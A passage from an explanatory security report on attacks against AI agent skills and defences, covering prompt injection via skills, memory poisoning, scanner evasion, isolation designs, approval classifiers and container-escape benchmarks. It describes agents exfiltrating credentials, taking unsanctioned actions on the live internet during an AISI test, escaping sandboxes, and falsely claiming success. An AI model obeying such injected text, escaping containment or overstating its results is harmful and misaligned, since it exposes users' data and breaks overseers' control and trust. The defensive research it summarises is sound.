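On popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the optimised wording scored lower, between 21% and 62%. The researchers had set the search to maximise the success rate without regard to stealth, but two of three scanners that inspect a skill's text still found nothing, and the third rated the skills low risk. Only one of four AI-based auditors flagged them, as did a commercial service that ran them in a monitored sandbox. After the researchers fed the detectors' findings back into the search, the auditor reported no issue and the sandbox service downgraded its verdict from malicious to suspicious. The package still appeared in 65.5% of answers from the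 one model tested.

These models are small and far from the state of the art, so the percentages are weak evidence about Claude or ChatGPT. They also measure how often the models recommended the package, which harms nobody until someone installs it. The rate fell to zero when the researchers removed the package's name from the skill or obscured it heavily. Simple disguises of the name made little difference, but a reviewer who lists every package a skill mentions and checks each one would have a fair chance of catching this attack.

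The sandbox contains the damage if a hosted assistant installs the package itself, but it no longer protects users once they copy the finished code to their own computers and install its dependencies. A bookkeeper who never writes code faces the same problem when the assistant recommends a "required" invoice viewer, which is the fake-prerequisite trick described in earlier sections.

### False and slanted answers

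A malicious invoice reader may be most profitable when it changes only the supplier's bank account number to the attacker's and reports the rest of the invoice correctly. The model passes the resulting table to the bookkeeper, who pays the attacker. The attack needs no network access, connector or sandbox escape. It also needs no instructions to mislead the model, because the script's output is the model's only source for what the invoice contains.

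Subtler attacks are written into a skill's text. Liu and colleagues found 26 public skills with instructions that could quietly alter an agent's decisions. An accounting skill, for example, might include an instruction to treat one supplier's price increases as routine, or to rank a particular lender first when the user asks about financing, and no single answer would look like an attack.

There is little published evidence on how these attacks affect users. Schmotz and colleagues include biased output among their attack categories, but they record only whether the agent complied. None of these studies tracked whether users acted on a false answer.

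A provider can catch a changed account number by having the model read the invoice directly and compare it with the script's table. The whole document then enters the context, including any hostile text, which uses up some of the context space that skills were designed to save. Comparing the number with the firm's own supplier records avoids this but works only for suppliers the firm has paid before.

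### Entries in memory that outlast the skill

Many assistants store notes about the user between sessions so users don't have to repeat their preferences. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the system writes to memory when a session ends and reads from it before the next one begins. In its attack model, the attacker inserts text once into a document or message that an otherwise harmless agent reads, and the effect appears in a later session.

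*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) examines how such text gets stored. The attacker's text may explicitly ask the model to remember something. The system prompt may tell the model to save useful facts without defining them precisely. The assistant may also store a summary when it compresses a long conversation. In each case, the selected content is stored without inspection.

Some agents also turn completed work into reusable procedures, in effect writing their own skills. If an attacker inserts an extra step into the original task, the procedure includes it. The agent then treats later runs that finish without an error as proof that the step is sound, and builds its revisions on it.

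*MemSecBench* (2026) contains a case similar to the bookkeeper's. An agent reviews a new supplier's document that includes a temporary instruction, and stores the instruction as a preference for that supplier without its time limit. The agent then keeps following the instruction after it expires, until somebody corrects the entry. The benchmark tracks attacks from the first write to memory through later use to repair, and every combination of agent software and model tested was susceptible.

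In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tried to plant false memories about the user through documents, web pages and code repositories. The assistants stored them in up to 99.8% of attempts with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6, which suggests that newer models are not necessarily cautious about what they save. The damage depends on whether a later conversation retrieves the false memory and the model acts on it.

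Invoice-reader could use this to keep influencing the model after the skill is deleted. Its SKILL.md contains an instruction to remember that the firm copies supplier correspondence to its accounts archive. The bookkeeper grows suspicious and deletes the skill, but the note remains and now looks like the bookkeeper's own preference. A month later, the model copies an email to the same address while using a different, harmless skill.

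Isolation stops one form of this attack. Coding assistants on a laptop read standing instructions from files such as CLAUDE.md at startup. Li and colleagues warn that a skill with permission to write files can alter these instructions and so affect sessions that don't use the skill. A per-session container discards such changes, but a hosted memory feature must store its entries outside the container for them to last. Anyone who removes a bad skill from a hosted assistant should therefore also check the stored memories.

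### Harmless skills that do harm together

Reviewers normally check skills one at a time. In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of skills that pass this check but cause harm together. One example combines a skill that loads configuration values, including secret keys, with a skill that sends data to a web address. Each does an ordinary job, but used in sequence they can send the keys to a stranger.

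The researchers argue that this follows from counting. They treat a skill as a set of capabilities, and what it can do as the ordered sequences of those capabilities. A skill with two capabilities has four sequences: each one alone, and the two in either order. If two such skills share no capabilities, the pair has four capabilities and 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 sequences. Checking the skills separately covers 8 of these and leaves 56 unchecked. Most of the 56 will be harmless or pointless, but finding each skill safe on its own does not show that they are all safe.

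To find out how often harm occurs in practice, the team chose eight malicious goals, such as stealing credentials or planting a backdoor, and split the abilities each goal requires into two halves. They searched 4,000 public skills for pairs that covered both halves, chose 70 pairs per goal, and ran all 560 in a sandboxed copy of OpenClaw. They counted an attack only if the harmful effect occurred.

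When the user's request contained hints that helped connect the two skills, attempts with unmodified pairs succeeded 27.9% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% on GPT-4o-mini. The team then edited the skills' instructions, usually adding about 40 tokens, and the success rates rose to 73.8% and 32.1%. Three commercial scanners still passed between 92% and 97% of the edited skills when checking each one individually.

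In this design, the attacker chooses both skills and writes the request. When the request contained only the ordinary task, unmodified pairs succeeded 17.0% of the time. Pairs picked at random succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is the closest figure to the risk that a user runs by accident. To attack the bookkeeper, an attacker would have to get both skills installed, perhaps by publishing one that complements a popular honest skill.

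Several of the eight goals make little sense on a provider's servers, because a disposable container has no SSH keys to steal and nowhere to leave a backdoor. But connectors create other ways for data to leak, even between legitimate skills. For example, one skill might extract suppliers' bank details from invoices, while another emails clients a summary of the month's work through the bookkeeper's mailbox. If the model includes the bank details in the summary, clients receive them even though no part of the system has malfunctioned.

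Running each skill in its own container, as recommended earlier, would not prevent this, because the model reads one skill's output and writes the next skill's input. IsolateGPT, a research design covered in the next section, also separates the models that handle each add-on. Any such design needs a rule, written by someone other than the skills' authors, about which information may pass from invoice-reader to the newsletter skill.

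## Limiting what a misled assistant can do

Some of these attacks will mislead the model, so a provider has to limit what a misled model can do. The provider can act when the assistant plans its work, when a developer submits a new skill to the catalogue, and when the model requests an action such as sending an email. Researchers have found gaps in the controls at all three points. This section tests each control against invoice-reader's instruction to forward a month of supplier emails to a false archive.

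### One isolated model per add-on

In most assistants, a single model reads the text of every add-on it uses, so one add-on's instructions can change how the model treats the others. *ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype assistant that avoids this by giving each third-party app its own model, memory and process. An app here means a description in ordinary language, usually with a connection to an online service.

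A central component called the hub receives the user's requests, and each app runs in a compartment called a spoke. Suppose the bookkeeper wants an invoice's total emailed to a client:

1. A planning model in the hub reads the request and the descriptions of the available apps, and picks an invoice app and a mail app.
2. The hub starts a spoke for the invoice app. With the bookkeeper's permission, it passes over the request and the data that the app needs.
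3. The spoke's own model reads the invoice app's instructions and does the work. It does not see the other apps' instructions.
4. To get the email sent, the spoke asks the hub for that function. The hub replies with the format that the request and the answer must follow, without revealing which app will do the job.
5. The hub shows the bookkeeper the completed request and, after approval, passes it to the mail app's spoke. The answer comes back the same way.

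Ordinary code, with no language model in it, carries these messages and discards any that break the agreed format. Hidden instructions can fit in free text but not in a field that accepts only a date or a number. Wu and colleagues knew of no reliable automatic filter for free text, so their system asks the user to approve messages that contain it.

The hub helps the user decide by comparing each request with the plan it made before any app ran. If an app asks for something outside the plan, the approval window shows a warning. Users can approve a kind of exchange once, for a session or permanently, but they must approve irreversible actions, such as sending an email, every time.

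The IsolateGPT team ran 1,598 attacks against its system and against a copy without isolation, both using GPT-4. In these attacks, apps tried to control one another or to steal data from other apps or from the assistant's memory. On the copy without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. In IsolateGPT, an attack could succeed only if the user approved the exchange it needed. IsolateGPT asked for approval in 7.6% of the attacks, always with a warning. By this measure, fewer than half as many attacks would have succeeded as on the copy without isolation, even if the user had approved every request. Nobody tested how real users would respond, and the case studies assume that users refuse when they see a warning.

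IsolateGPT completed ordinary tasks with apps as accurately as the copy without isolation, but more slowly. The delay was under 30% for about three-quarters of the 103 test queries, but this understates the delay when apps are used, because 42 of those queries used no app. Queries that needed several apps took about twice as long on average, for example 65 seconds instead of 30. A sample of the queries cost 1.85 times as much to run.

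In this design, invoice-reader's instructions would reach only the model in its own spoke. That model might follow them and request a month of supplier emails from the hub. The hub's plan for totalling an invoice does not involve the mailbox, so the bookkeeper would see a warning. But the design does not prevent attacks within a single app. If invoice-reader replaced the supplier's bank account number with the skill author's, the false number would fit the agreed format and pass through the hub.

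### How apps attacked the hub

The hub still read text that the apps' authors controlled. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) showed that the hub's planning model treated the apps' descriptions as trusted, and that a second model in the hub, which managed the work step by step, read each app's raw output. The paper used these weaknesses for three attacks. In each, a user wanted a taxi fare from two apps, MetroHail and QuickRide, one of which was malicious.

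| Attack | Where the malicious text was | What the user received |
|---|---|---|
| Execution flow disruption | An app's output, which claimed that all fare apps were compromised | A vague report of a technical problem, and no fare from the honest app |
| Execution manager hijack | QuickRide's output, which told the hub's model to raise its rival's price | QuickRide's normal fare beside an inflated one for MetroHail |
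| Planner manipulation | QuickRide's description, which told the planner to leave MetroHail out | QuickRide's fare only |

Wu and colleagues reported that a similar attempt to raise a rival's fare failed because the instruction could not act outside the malicious app's spoke. Li, Mallick and colleagues later got an instruction out by making the spoke repeat it as its answer. They give one worked example of each attack and no success rates, which shows that the attacks are possible but not how often they would work.

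The planner manipulation also breaks the assumption in IsolateGPT's design that somebody reviews app descriptions before publication. The major skill marketplaces don't require this review. A malicious invoice-reader could therefore use its description to keep a legitimate invoice skill out of the plan, or include an instruction in its output for the hub's model to check the mailbox next.

### Planning before reading any add-on

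Li, Mallick and colleagues' own design, ACE, makes the plan before any of its models has read an app's text. ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, the design's three phases.

A model that sees only the user's request writes an abstract plan, which is a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model does not know which apps the user has installed, so it invents placeholders, each with a name, a description, and types for its inputs and output. For a request to summarise a document, it might invent one that loads documents and another that summarises text. The program fixes the order of the steps, and nothing an app returns later can add a step.

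A second model produces the concrete plan by matching each placeholder with an installed app. It evaluates each pairing separately, so QuickRide's description cannot affect its assessment of MetroHail. If several apps fit, ACE prefers combinations that need fewer privileges, such as file or network access.

ACE then checks where the data would go. In the paper's simplest version, each piece of data has a label, which is a set of categories such as {financial} or {personal}, and each app has a clearance of the same kind. Data with label L may go to an app with clearance C only if:

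L ⊆ C

When a step combines data with labels L₁ and L₂, the result has the label L₁ ∪ L₂. Anything an app returns gets the app's whole clearance as its label, because the app may have mixed in any data it was allowed to see. The checker tracks labels through the program and analyzes each loop repeatedly until the labels stop changing.

Suppose a plan loads bank details, labelled {financial}, and passes them to an email app with the clearance {personal}. ACE rejects the plan before anything runs because {financial} is not a subset of {personal}. The bookkeeper would need this kind of rule to keep suppliers' bank details out of a newsletter.

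During execution, ACE runs each app in its own container with only the privileges it needs, and all messages pass through a coordinating program. ACE treats an app's output as a number or a string of text and never places it in a model's context.

None of the 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent succeeded against ACE. InjecAgent, a standard set of tests in which an app returns hostile text, also supplied most of the attacks on IsolateGPT. The test counted an attack as successful if the assistant called the attacker's app, so it did not measure whether an app could return false information.

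This protection made the assistant less useful. With the best pair of models, GPT-4o for the abstract plan and o3-mini for the matching, ACE completed 75.2% of the users' tasks. With a single model doing both jobs, it completed between 47.2% and 67.8%. Many failures happened because the planner didn't know which apps were installed. For example, when asked to "find my future flight", it invented a tool for searching new flights, but the installed app looked up existing reservations, so ACE found no match and stopped. Newer models might guess better, but they would still have to plan without knowing the installed apps.

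ACE also requires users to label their own data, and it cannot detect a leak of anything they forget to label. It handles only single requests, so it does not support the follow-up questions that make up much of a normal conversation.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, also separates planning from untrusted text. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes one model that plans and issues actions, and another that reads untrusted data and can send the planner only narrow requests to clear up an ambiguity. According to Li, Mallick and colleagues, CaMeL also attaches fine-grained permissions to data, which a custom Python interpreter enforces as the plan runs. With either design, hostile text in a supplier's PDF could not add a forwarding step to the plan.

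### Whether these designs fit skills

Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text conflicts with the purpose of skills. A legitimate invoice skill might tell the model to treat credit notes as negative amounts and to look for a purchase order number on anything over a certain sum. ACE's planner would never read those rules. Etteib and colleagues conclude that CaMeL-style isolation cannot apply to content that has to instruct the privileged model.

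This objection holds for ACE and CaMeL as they stand. ACE expects an app with typed inputs and outputs, whereas SKILL.md is free prose. But parts of these designs can still help, and a builder can adapt them in at least three ways.

An assistant can give each skill a separate context, so that the main model never reads SKILL.md. A second model reads it together with the invoice and returns the supplier, amount and due date in fixed fields. The rule about credit notes still works, because it matters only while the second model reads the invoice. The forwarding instruction reaches a model that has no access to the mailbox. Claude Code already has a suitable mechanism. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes how developers can configure a subagent, a helper with its own context, to start with named skills loaded.

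The assistant should trust the second model's answer no more than it trusts the skill. Anthropic warns that if an assistant trusts a subagent's report more than ordinary tool output, attackers gain a new way to manipulate it. Code can check the types of amounts and dates, but a supplier's name is free text and could contain an instruction. Using a second model this way suits skills that turn one document into a few facts, but not a month-end skill that has to read mail, update a ledger and send reminders.

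**Declared permissions.** A separate program can decide which actions are allowed, whatever a skill tells the model to do. According to *Harnessing Agent Skills*, the skill states what it needs and the host sets the permissions, taking account of its own rules for the user, the workspace and the platform. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) defines a permission as a pair of a resource and a level of access, such as (uploaded file, read). Each action requires a permission, and the sandbox refuses any action that the skill's declared permissions do not cover.

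The SKILL.md format has no binding field for declaring what a skill may access, so a provider would have to add one or write the declarations itself. A skill's author can also declare more access than the skill needs. The author of an invoice-reading skill could request mailbox access "to match invoices with payments", and many users would accept that. *SkillScope* (2026) points out that a skill's privileges can be right for one task and excessive for another, which is a reason to grant them by task. A bookkeeper might allow mailbox access for matching payments in March, but not every time the skill loads.

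In existing products, one approval at installation usually covers every action a skill may later direct, as Li and colleagues found when they compared skills with older add-ons. *SkillGuard* (2026) adds that current hosts have no unified way to control both the text a skill puts in the context and the effects of its actions.

A provider could let only skills its staff have reviewed shape the assistant's plan, and then fix the plan before the model reads a document such as a PDF invoice. This keeps a hostile PDF from changing the plan, but protection against a hostile skill author depends on the quality of the review.

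A separate context with no connectors is the best of these options for invoice-reader, because the skill's advertised job needs only the invoice. Skills that coordinate several services need permissions and checks on their actions. In both cases, the provider must also decide which skills to admit.

### Checking skills before admission

Scanners read a skill's files and return a verdict, using fixed rules, a language model or both. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested eight scanners against skill authors who try to avoid detection. They collected 1,613 malicious skills, all matching published threat lists, from an archive of ClawHub. They then used their tool, SkillCloak, to disguise the skills without changing what they did.

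One method, which the team calls packing, got more than 90% of the skills past every scanner. A lighter method, which rewrites the suspicious parts, got more than 80% past most of the rule-based scanners. These percentages count only skills that the scanner had flagged before they were disguised. Two of the scanners were expensive to run, so the team tested them on a random sample of 100 skills. On a benchmark of ordinary tasks, Codex and Claude Code did no worse with the disguised skills than with the originals.

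SkillCloak had an advantage because it faced open-source scanners, whose rules anyone can read. A private scanner would be harder to evade, though an attacker could submit many versions of a skill and learn from which ones are accepted. A provider can fingerprint a skill's files during the scan and check the fingerprint before each run, but this blocks skills that update themselves and doesn't catch a disguise that was already there during the scan. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping scanners as a lightweight first filter and judging a skill by what it does when it runs.

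Their second tool, SkillDetonate, makes that possible by having an ordinary agent use the skill in a monitored sandbox, with markers in place of real secrets. The tool follows each marker through files, programs, network traffic and the model's context. It raises an alarm if a marker is being sent to an unapproved address, if the skill writes outside its permitted folders, or if it installs a program from an untrusted source. The tool treats instructions that appear only during the run the same way.

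The table gives the share of skills that SkillDetonate and Cisco's scanner flagged. The injected attacks come from the SkillJect benchmark, and the real ones are 622 malicious skills from the MalSkillBench collection.

| Skills tested | SkillDetonate | Cisco's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Injected attacks, original | 98.0% | 64.0% |
| Injected attacks, rewritten | 96.7% | 5.3% |
| Injected attacks, packed | 95.3% | 24.0% |
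| Real attacks, original | 87.6% | 98.6% |
| Real attacks, rewritten | 83.8% | 10.1% |
| Real attacks, packed | 90.5% | 9.6% |
| Harmless skills (false alarms) | 2.0% | 11.3% |

Across the three forms, SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of the injected attacks and 87.3% of the real ones. Cisco's scanner did better on the undisguised real skills, so it is worth using both. In most of the cases that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not act on it, so there was nothing to observe. Other missed attacks needed a server or an account that the test did not supply. A skill can also try to detect the test environment and act harmlessly there.

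The 2% false alarm rate comes from only 150 harmless samples, or about three alarms, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. Even 2% matters when most skills are honest. Suppose a provider tests 100,000 skills of which 160 are malicious, the lowest of the prevalence estimates given earlier:

- Malicious skills caught: 160 × 0.873 ≈ 140
- Harmless skills flagged: 99,840 × 0.02 ≈ 2,000

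Only about one alarm in 15 would be real, and about 20 malicious skills would go undetected. Each test takes about 153 seconds, so testing the whole catalogue takes about 177 days of machine time, which a provider can spread over many machines. Reviewing 2,000 alarms by hand is realistic for a large provider, but a small company would do better to admit only the few dozen skills its staff need.

Other recent detectors have a similar problem. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, translate a skill's prose into simple program steps and analyse them together with its scripts. In a test of 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, their scanner found 95.2% of the malicious ones, and 80.2% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that it flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless skills, far too many for automatic rejection. With further tests and manual checks,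 the team confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157 on ClawHub, nearly 1%. Etteib and colleagues scanned about 134,000 skills. Reviewers confirmed 131 of the 359 flagged skills as malicious, and another 80 were offensive security tools. The paper gives a precision of 83%, which does not match those counts.

Running the invoice-reading skill in a monitored sandbox before admitting it would probably expose a script that sends the invoice to its author, provided that the tester marks the sample invoice as sensitive. This is necessary because the secrets SkillDetonate tracks by default are more like password files. The test would reveal the forwarding instruction only if it included a fake mailbox and the agent followed the instruction. A changed bank account number breaks no rule about files or networks, so the tester has to compare the skill's answers with invoices whose contents are known.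 Some of these should be for large amounts, in case the skill behaves differently above a certain amount.

### Asking the user

For skills that pass admission, the next safeguard is to check each action before it takes effect. The simplest check is to ask the user. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Code could read freely but needed approval to write files, run commands or use the network. As noted earlier, users approved about 93% of the prompts.

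That figure does not prove carelessness, since most requests in ordinary work deserve approval. But Anthropic also found that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows, and saw signs of this within weeks of the launch. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users did. They also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they had switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. Watching works only if users can notice trouble before the agent does something irreversible, such as forwarding an email.

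Approval prompts work better if the user can understand them. Anthropic considers it unreasonable to expect office workers to judge technical commands, but a bookkeeper can judge "Forward 43 supplier emails to an address you have never written to". A provider can reserve prompts for actions like this and let the sandbox contain the others, so users have fewer prompts to read. The agent loop should write the prompt, using the real recipient and number of messages. If the model writes it, invoice-reader's author can influence the wording, and the prompt may describe the transfer as a routine backup.

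### Automatic checks on actions

A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can separate actions that may go ahead from those that need to stop. Claude Code's auto mode uses one to approve safe actions without asking the user. In Anthropic's own testing, it caught about 83% of overeager behaviour, meaning actions that go beyond what the user asked for, before it took effect. That figure describes an agent doing too much on its own initiative, so the classifier might catch a larger or smaller share of the harmful actions caused by a skill written to look legitimate.

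Many users now rely on this check by default. As of 12 November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In August, only sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans did. Programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK still start in manual mode.

A stricter classifier also blocks more legitimate actions. *Parallax* (2026) tested one system of checks on 50 legitimate actions, such as writing files, building software and sending email. The system blocked none of them with its default settings and 18 with its strictest settings. The classifier caused 14 of those 18 errors because it had learned to recognise malicious text and mistook ordinary actions for it. The default settings avoid this by sending the kinds of action it often misjudges to a second check that considers the context.

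Context matters for invoice-reader because forwarding mail can look legitimate by itself. A classifier that is also given the bookkeeper's request, "What is the total on this invoice?", can detect that the request doesn't call for forwarding a month of mail.

Anthropic also uses a classifier, which can be a small, fast model, to inspect tool results before they enter the assistant's context. The company prefers this to searching the logs later, because a log of a successful attack shows only an authorised action. Like other defences of this kind, the classifier would help more against hostile text in a supplier's PDF than against a malicious SKILL.md.

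### When the user pastes the attack

Anthropic reports that in February 2026 one of its researchers tested the company's own staff by emailing an employee a friendly request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The employee ran it. The prompt looked like routine set-up work, but one step was to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. When the team ran the same prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

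The 25 runs all used the same prompt, so they show that Claude followed that prompt reliably but don't measure how often employees would fall for such an email. The reason for the failure applies beyond this prompt. Anthropic's model-level defences judge an action by whether it fits the user's intent, and here the user gave the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment, such as blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials out of reach, work in this situation.

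Separating the planner from untrusted text would not have helped either, because IsolateGPT and ACE both treat the user's request as trusted. ACE's plan would have included the theft as an ordinary step. Its information-flow check could have stopped the plan only if somebody had labelled the credentials beforehand.

Invoice-reader's author can use the same trick without sending an email. The skill could end its answer with a line such as "To reconcile these invoices, paste the following request", followed by text that asks for the supplier emails. Once the user pasted it, the mailbox would be part of the IsolateGPT hub's own plan, so the hub would show no warning. Rules that depend on the destination would still hold, such as a ban on forwarding mail in bulk to an address outside the firm, whoever asks.

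After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt in Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the thread so it would notice if an agent picked up the text. Anyone investigating a suspicious skill should be equally careful about pasting its instructions into email or chat that an assistant can read.

### Narrow permissions for connectors

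The most dependable way to limit a misled model is to give it access to less. Anthropic gives the example of a database connector, where an agent that can only read the data is safe to deploy much more widely than one that can also change it. The same approach works for the bookkeeper's mailbox. The table assumes that the model tries to carry out invoice-reader's instruction.

| Mailbox permission | What the forwarding instruction achieves |
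|---|---|
| None | Nothing, because the model has no mail action to request |
| Read one folder of invoices | The model can read those messages but cannot send them |
| Read all mail and write drafts | A draft to the false archive, which the bookkeeper might send by mistake |
| Send only to existing contacts | Nothing, unless the attacker's address is already a contact |
| Send and forward to anyone | The author receives a month of supplier emails |

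Read access to mail can still lead to leaks. Mail that the model has read stays in its context, and the model could send it out through another tool, for example by including it in a web address that it fetches, unless the network controls described earlier also cover that tool.

*Parallax* describes loading tools only for the turns that need them. When no tools are loaded, the model has no actions to propose. A provider could use this to switch off the mailbox while invoice-reader works. But SKILL.md stays in the context after the task ends, so if the bookkeeper then asked for help answering a client's email, the mailbox would come back while the bad instruction was still there. The restriction has to last as long as the skill's text remains in the context, which is another advantage of giving the skill its own context and deleting it afterwards.

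The operator of a remote connector can also change its behaviour after the user has approved it. Anthropic continues to review the connectors in its own directory, and advises users to treat all others as untrusted and test them on made-up data first. Even a reviewed connector that works correctly delivers unreviewed content, such as emails from strangers.

The credentials behind a connector should also grant only limited access. In Cowork, each session gets a token with reduced rights, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own login. If invoice-reader misuses a session, Anthropic can cut off that session's access at once, and the bookkeeper can still read mail as usual.

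## Testing whether the sandbox holds

Narrow permissions limit what a misled model can do, but they don't stop a script from breaking out of its container or finding a way to send data out. The settings chosen for invoice-reader should prevent both. But the leaks from ChatGPT's container and Amazon's Sandbox mode showed that settings are weak evidence that a sandbox holds, so a provider has to test its own by attacking it before a skill's author does.

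### The order of work

The claim "skills run securely" is too vague to test, so the provider needs to make more specific ones. For invoice-reader, it can claim that the script has no access to the host, to other tenants or to the network. To test these claims, the tester puts a marker (a unique string of text) on the host and another in a second customer's sandbox, and runs a server on the internet. If code in invoice-reader's sandbox returns either marker, or the server receives anything from it, at least one of the claims is false.

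The tester then assumes that the attacker already runs code inside the sandbox, as skills do, and so also switches off the assistant's own filters. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes an experiment in which a language model looked for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the kind of bypass. The provider should know whether the sandbox is safe only while such a list works.

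The tests should run against the version that customers get, with its default settings. The tester repeats the whole set after a fix, because closing one route can open another, and after every new kernel, container image, proxy rule or allowlist entry.

Tests that use an AI model as the attacker also need to be contained. On 28 July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute noticed unusual amounts of data leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking skills. It had run one exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Network monitoring revealed the problem, so somebody should watch the traffic during tests. Checks of the network need to use the real network path, but simple scripts are enough for them. A free-running model should run in a closed copy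 of the system.

### Checking the settings from inside

A provider can start with simple scripted checks. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) contains 51, written in Python. Nineteen look for information about the system and its files, 17 try to change files or permissions, and eight try to communicate with the outside. The other seven attempt plainly harmful actions, such as filling the disk or gaining administrator rights.

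The team ran its tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for testing AI models. Dyff runs untrusted code under gVisor as an ordinary user and blocks all network traffic except to a few internal addresses. All eight attempts to communicate failed, including name lookups, web requests, email and cloud storage. The same attempts all succeeded on a researcher's laptop. Providers should also run each check on an unrestricted machine first to confirm that it can succeed, because a broken check would fail in the sandbox even if the sandbox didn't block it.

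On Dyff, the checks found keys and internal addresses in the container's environment variables, and the developers had to review whether the code needed them. The secrets were inside the sandbox even though gVisor and the network rules were working as intended.

For the riskier checks, Rabin and colleagues inferred the result without carrying out the action. For example, they took write access to a folder as a sign that code could fill the disk. That was prudent on a live system that might have been badly configured, but a provider with a disposable copy of the system can carry out the action and observe the result. The suite also doesn't test access to metadata addresses, where cloud machines fetch their credentials, or to another customer's sandbox.

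### Checking the ways out

Dyff's network rules left some internal addresses open because its container software needs them. Most sandboxes have similar exceptions, and the leaks described earlier went through them. Testers learn little about these exceptions by confirming that the sandbox blocks an ordinary website.

| Route | What to try from inside | Where to look for the result |
|---|---|---|
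| Name lookups | Look up a name under a domain that the tester owns, using the sandbox's normal resolver | The domain's own name server |
| Permitted services | Store a harmless marker in an unrelated account at each allowed service | The unrelated account |
| Internal services | Leave a marker in a package proxy or cache | A sandbox belonging to another account |
| Metadata addresses | Request credentials, both directly and through the proxy | The reply, which should contain nothing |
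| Updates | Repeat every check after each change, and on a schedule | Differences from the previous run |

The third column matters because error messages inside the sandbox can mislead. A script may report that a DNS lookup failed even though the name, and any data hidden in it, has already reached the outside server. SandboxEval's published result for lookups covers direct contact with an outside DNS server, so a lookup forwarded by the sandbox's own resolver needs a separate check.

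Scheduled tests catch changes that nobody announced. For example, a customer who repeated the first check every day would have noticed that AWS had withdrawn its first fix for name lookups.

For invoice-reader, which needs no network access, every row should be empty. If the bookkeeper later gets the exchange-rate lookup, the tester adds a check that the proxy blocks everything except the approved currency codes.

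### Letting a model try to escape

Scripts can only check for weaknesses that somebody thought of. An AI model can explore, and it can also simulate an attacker who uses one. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a public benchmark built at AISI and the University of Oxford to measure how well models can escape container sandboxes.

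The benchmark uses nested sandboxes, with the model working in a container that runs inside a virtual machine. The researchers place a file holding a secret string, the flag, in the virtual machine's own file system, where the container cannot read it. A model that submits the exact string has escaped the container, but it is still inside the virtual machine, so the escape does no harm. Some models falsely claim success, and requiring the exact string also catches those claims. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 86.7% of the failed runs that the team analysed.

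Each of the 18 tasks contains one planted weakness with a known solution:

- **Orchestration (4 tasks).** Faults in Kubernetes, the software many companies use to manage containers across machines, such as an account with too many rights.
- **Runtime (8 tasks).** Containers with excessive privileges or access to Docker's controls, and old versions of runc, the program that starts most containers.
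- **Kernel (6 tasks).** Mostly unpatched flaws in old versions of Linux.

The model gets a command line, usually with administrator rights inside the container, and a tool for submitting the flag. The instructions tell the model that it is in a container and has to get out, but they don't identify the weakness. The model has network access but no search tool, and nobody monitors for intrusions.

Every model attempted every task five times. The first nine models could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and many attempts cost around a dollar. The team then tested newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues describe as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026).

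### Results by difficulty

A security expert rated each task from 1 (under ten minutes for an experienced person) to 5 (an hour or two). Two other experts broadly agreed with the ratings. The table gives the share of runs that ended in an escape for four of the models.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
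| 2 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 41% | 69% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 14% | 33% | 47% | 87% |
| All | 18 | 52% | 66% | 64% | 84% |
| Token limit per run | | 2.5 million | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |

Mythos Preview, which dates from April 2026, escaped at least once on every task. Developers have released stronger models since, so the benchmark no longer separates the best models. The newer models did better than Opus 4.5, but they also had 40 times as many tokens, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the larger budget. In the first round, success rose steadily with each multiplication of the token budget.

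The expert difficulty ratings predicted the models' results poorly at the highest levels. Every model in the table did worse on level 4 than on level 5. Both level 4 tasks are Kubernetes problems that require several steps, whereas two of the three level 5 tasks are well-documented kernel flaws. A provider shouldn't assume that a model can't carry out an attack just because it would take a person a long time.

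Marchand and colleagues give two overall figures for Opus 4.5. The 49% in the main results is a share of runs, with 44 escapes in 90 planned runs. (The 52% in the table above is the same 44 escapes out of the 84 runs that counted.) The 56% appears later, beside the finding that Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on 100% of samples. It matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, 10 of 18, although the paper also calls these tasks "samples". The comparable figures for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview are therefore 56% and 100% of tasks, or 49% and 84% of runs.

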